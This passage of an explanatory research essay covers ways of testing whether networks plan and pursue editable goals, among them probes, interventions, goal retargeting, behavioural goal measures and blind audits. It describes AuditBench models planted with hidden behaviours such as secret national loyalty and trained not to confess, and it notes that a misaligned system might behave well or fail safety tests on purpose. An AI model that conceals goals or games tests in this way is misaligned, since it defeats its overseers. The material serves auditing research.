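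If researchers edit what looks like a plan in a network's activations and its behavior doesn't change, the result could also have several causes. The network may have no plan, or the researchers may have changed a copy that doesn't affect its actions. It could also be a full optimizer that recomputed its plan and discarded the edited one because it was worse. Reading the activations again a few steps later would help identify this last case, since replanning would have overwritten the edit.

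Extra computation can help even a network that does no search, as a commenter suggested about the Sokoban network's thinking steps. A better version of this test would keep the problem the same size and add dead ends. A network that examines alternatives should then need more time, but there is less reason to expect this of a network that only refines its representation of the position.

### Reading out a plan and changing it

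Hanna and Ameisen's model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has no plan, even though its future outputs are predictable. A lander that flies straight to red ground poses the same problem. If the activations show where the craft and the red ground are, a probe can work out every position in between, whether or not the network has worked them out itself. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as a second probe that sees only the network's input. In the Craftax study, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, that baseline did as well as the probes on the activations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often made its next task obvious.

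Even a probe that beats the baseline may read information that the network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues think earlier probes on the Sokoban network relied partly on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Suppose channel A holds the plan, and channel B rises and falls with A but affects nothing. A probe that weights the two equally will predict the plan well. But if researchers push the activations one unit in the probe's direction, A moves by only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the push also moves B. If the behavior changes only when A moves by at least 0.8, the intervention fails even though the probe was accurate.

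Causal interventions need a baseline too. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their Qwen-3 interventions on randomly chosen features. Setting random features to zero sometimes made the models worse at choosing "a" or "an", but multiplying them by five did not make the models better. Improvement is therefore more convincing than damage here, because many changes can break a network but few will make it better at one particular thing.

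Even if changing a plan inside the network changes its behavior as predicted, the test doesn't show how the network produced the plan. The network might have compared several routes and kept one, or retrieved the only route it had stored for that kind of map. An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the removed part was unused, because another part may do the same job when the first is missing. A very large change can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

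Researchers using interventions can also confuse a different goal with a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes decoding an agent's planned steps and its internal map, including where it places itself and the goal. Researchers can then judge its actions against that map. Suppose a lander flies left although the landing pad is on the right. If its map puts the pad on the left, it may have the intended goal but a wrong map. The paper also warns against relying on behavior alone, since a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, when doing so serves those goals.

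### Swapping the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed aligning an AI by "retargeting the search". The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept for what its developers want, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search that accepts different goals. The developers would find both, then set the search to pursue the concept. They would still have to choose a good target, but they would no longer have to hope that training had produced the right inner objective.

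Retargeting can test what a network contains with any clearly different target, whether or not it is desirable, such as blue ground instead of red. Evidence for a single editable goal would be one edit that redirects everything that served the old goal, including how the network chooses a route, handles obstacles and decides to stop. The old goal should no longer affect its behavior. The network should also find means to the new goal that it never needed for the old one, and the edit should work for a target that training never rewarded.

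Editing a bundle of rules would usually change only part of the behavior. Suppose a lander has 20 rules that mention red ground, each with its own detector for red. Changing one detector changes one rule, so the lander might steer toward blue ground but slow down only over red. Redirecting it completely would take 20 edits.

The test can be misleading if all 20 rules depend on the same detector, because one edit to it then redirects them all and makes the lander look as though it is using search to pursue a goal. To expose this, researchers could put the blue ground somewhere that none of the rules can reach, such as behind an unfamiliar kind of ridge. The same problem arises with the maze-solving network, which often went to a location that researchers had marked in its activations, though nobody knows whether it searched for a route.

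The Craftax agent responded more like a bundle. The weights that changed most when the researcher retrained it to hunt zombies overlapped heavily with those that changed most when it was retrained to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. Retraining on the same goal with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, whereas randomly chosen sets would have had almost none in common. But each set was tied to a particular goal, and the researcher found no common set of weights that could redirect the agent to an arbitrary goal. A language model trained on text about many goals might be easier to redirect.

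*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a cleaner setting for the test. A small agent moves around a four-by-four grid with three colored keys and a moving obstacle. Training alternates between periods that mainly reward collecting the purple key and periods that mainly reward collecting the blue one. By the end of most periods, the agent earned an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95, close to the maximum, although early in training it needed more than one period to learn either task. The author suspects that the network has a separate part for the goal, and planned to edit that part so that the agent would collect a key of another color without retraining.

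The quick switching does not establish this, because the agent could keep a set of rules for moving toward keys and relearn only which color activates them. The planned edit would be better evidence of an editable goal, but a four-by-four grid has little room for the detours that would distinguish a search from a shared detector.

A failed goal swap is weak evidence against search. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of asking Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Stockfish searches, but its shortcuts for finding promising moves are specialized for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal. A network that also combines search with specialized heuristics might respond badly to a new goal because those heuristics no longer fit.

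Rohin Shah added that a model's behavior may depend mostly on which plans it generates, as in the hospital example, so changing the criterion would not remove the main influence on its behavior. Shah also thought that the systems we care about would probably not contain a retargetable search.

It is also difficult to find the right goal to edit. A network might call the same search many times for different subgoals, such as getting over a ridge on the way to red ground. Editing that subgoal would send the craft to the wrong side of the ridge once, and then it would resume its trip. Wentworth proposes editing only the outermost call, whose goal gives rise to the others. A lasting change across many trips would therefore be better evidence than a single redirected movement.

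Wentworth thinks even an adult human could be retargeted in this way, because people can take on almost any job and work out how to do it. He adds that most people spend little of their time using this ability and mostly act "out of cache". So a successful swap can reveal a search that explains only a small part of a system's ordinary behavior.

### Testing a network that heads for red ground

Suppose a lander trained on red pads flies to a red crater. To learn how it steers, researchers build a course with a ridge between the lander and the crater. The ridge has two gaps, and the left one leads to a dead end.

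While the craft is still 30 steps from the ridge, researchers probe the network for the gap that the craft will use. If this probe does much better than one trained on the picture of the course, and the craft switches gaps when they rewrite the plan to use the other one, that would be strong evidence against Barnett's three rules, which respond only to the position of the red ground. But a network that had stored routes for familiar ridges could give the same results.

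New ridges and extra time help to distinguish stored routes from search. The researchers build ridges unlike those in training and let the craft hover for up to 20 steps before it moves. If the craft has only stored routes, hovering will not help it on a ridge that those routes don't fit. If it can do a partial search, it should solve some of the new courses, and more of them when it hovers first, until the detours become too long for it. If it is a full optimizer, it should keep improving on harder courses, given enough time and memory.

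Researchers can also erase the network's memory between steps. This would hardly affect a rule-following lander, but one that builds a plan over many steps should no longer manage long detours, though it might still fly straight over open ground. If erasing one part of the network makes the lander prefer a corner of the map, it probably has competing tendencies. The researchers would then have to repeat the other tests in situations where each tendency dominates.

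In the most demanding test, researchers change the craft's apparent goal from red to green, a color that training never rewarded, and fly it on courses with new ridges. If the craft ignores red ground and steers around the ridges to green ground, a search with a separate, editable goal is by far the best explanation. If it reaches green ground in the open but crashes into ridges, it may have a set of rules that share a color detector. If it still flies to red ground, the researchers may have edited the wrong feature.

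A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these results differ as evidence. If the probe succeeds on 90% of networks that search and 60% of those that do not, a success multiplies the odds that a network searches by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the swap to green on new courses succeeds on 30% of networks that search and 1% of the others, a success multiplies the odds by 30, which could settle the question. A failure multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, which leaves the question fairly open.

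### Scoring goals from behavior

Researchers often can't open a network, so they also need measures that use only its behavior. The comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues applied to their grid-world policies has the same form as an earlier one by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It starts with an equal prior for each explanation and gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

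where p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are, as before, the probabilities of the path τ under the two explanations.

In the grid world, an agent's goal is to reach one of four colored balloons, and it usually takes one of the best available steps toward it. A device reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The table gives −ln of the probability of each path under each explanation, so the lower figure indicates the better explanation.

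| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.5 | 92.1 |

For the straight path, the difference before rounding is 6.85, so the odds favor an agent by e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The last two rows are more relevant to a context-dependent policy. There, the verdict on the same path reverses when the observer allows agents to change goals. So whether a network with changing goals scores as an agent can depend on an assumption the observer makes in advance.

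The choice of devices also matters. If they include every possible program, some of them are planners, and describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which would restore some of the difference. They also say that a purely reactive system can fit the agent description, as with AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without its tree search. A high probability of being an agent is therefore no evidence that a network searches.

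MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts a system's choices compared with random guessing. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n options, it is

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

where E averages over the system's actual choices. The prediction π_β(a | s) is proportional to e^(β·U(a, s)), where U(a, s) is the expected utility of choosing a in situation s. When β is 0 the prediction is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of the goal. Varying β lets the measure recognize an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly.

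Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. The prediction's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative and the measure doesn't depend on the direction of the preference.

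For a series of choices, the measure adds up a term for each, based on expected future utility. Ten two-way choices can therefore give a score as high as 6.9, which makes scores from tasks of different lengths hard to compare.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well by accident. The score stayed high when the measure was not restricted to a given utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a goal other than the one that produced the policy.

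They also prove that when an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, if a lander's position just before touchdown determines where it lands, a lander that aims for red ground will score at least as high for that position as for landing on red ground. This helps observers detect goal-directedness without waiting for distant outcomes, but a high score does not necessarily identify an agent's final goal.

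The result depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. As with the calculator, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for producing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. An observer who doesn't think to measure red ground may get a misleadingly low score for the lander. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may take too much computation for complicated tasks.

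A score may not carry over to new situations either. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different places. They think understanding a network's internal algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they considered behavioral measures more practical.

### Blind tests with a planted behavior

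In a blind test, one group trains a model to have a hidden tendency, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behavior and half on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

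The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning the target model, it made ten guesses about the planted behavior and succeeded if at least one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used an auxiliary model to generate varied text for the target to continue.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator, which might use the tool too little or fail to separate the evidence from noise.

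A correct guess identifies what a model tends to do, not how it does it. A model with a secret loyalty might compare possible answers by how much they help its favored country, or it might have learned to praise that country whenever certain topics come up. The investigator would succeed in either case by naming the loyalty. The researchers know which behavior they planted because they chose the training data, but they don't know which mechanism training produced.

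Even models trained to have a particular behavior may not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven.

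A blind test of mechanism would need networks whose internal workings someone already knew. Researchers could build either three rules or a route planner's search into a lander's weights by hand, though such networks might be easier to understand than trained ones. Training one lander to imitate the rules and another to imitate the planner would not be enough, because the second might learn the planner's answers without learning to plan.

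### AI agents as investigators

The Sokoban network's mechanism is closer to being known, because several teams have studied it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, Du and Chung (2026) used the network to test whether AI agents could repeat such work. Their system, Station, lets six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts before the runs.

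Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. Two other systems for automated research recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The original paper came out in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. But the other systems used some of the same models and scored much lower, which suggests that memorization alone would not have been enough.

Station's agents did better at finding information with probes than at explaining how the network builds its plans or changing those plans. They missed that the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The way a plan grows is part of the evidence on whether the network searches, whereas a probe that predicts the next ten moves can work equally well on a stored route.

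Part of Station's success came from two added mechanisms. A supervising agent made the others stay with a research direction for a minimum period, and in regular reviews the agents had to say whether their work would interest a human researcher. With both removed, the recovery rate fell to 57.9%, and findings from interventions dropped markedly. Agents without the two mechanisms tended to keep probing for more concepts instead of changing the network's behavior with those they had found.

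One author of the original paper also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. Three quarters of them scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

These results suggest that AI agents could soon run the easier tests on many networks, but most of the added evidence would be of the weakest kind. With the invented numbers from the lander example, one successful probe on each of 1,000 networks would raise the odds of search in each by a factor of only 1.5. Further probes on the same network would each raise the odds by less than that, because they might all pick up the same information that the network doesn't use. A system for testing many networks would have to reward agents for following a probe with an intervention, and then with a goal swap on unfamiliar problems.

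Using agents to run such a test would also require a way to check their conclusions. Du and Chung could grade the agents against a published paper, using a language model whose judgments agreed closely with a human expert's. For a network that nobody has studied, there is no paper to compare against. The agents could still predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, such as which route the network will take after a particular edit, and others could then check the prediction.
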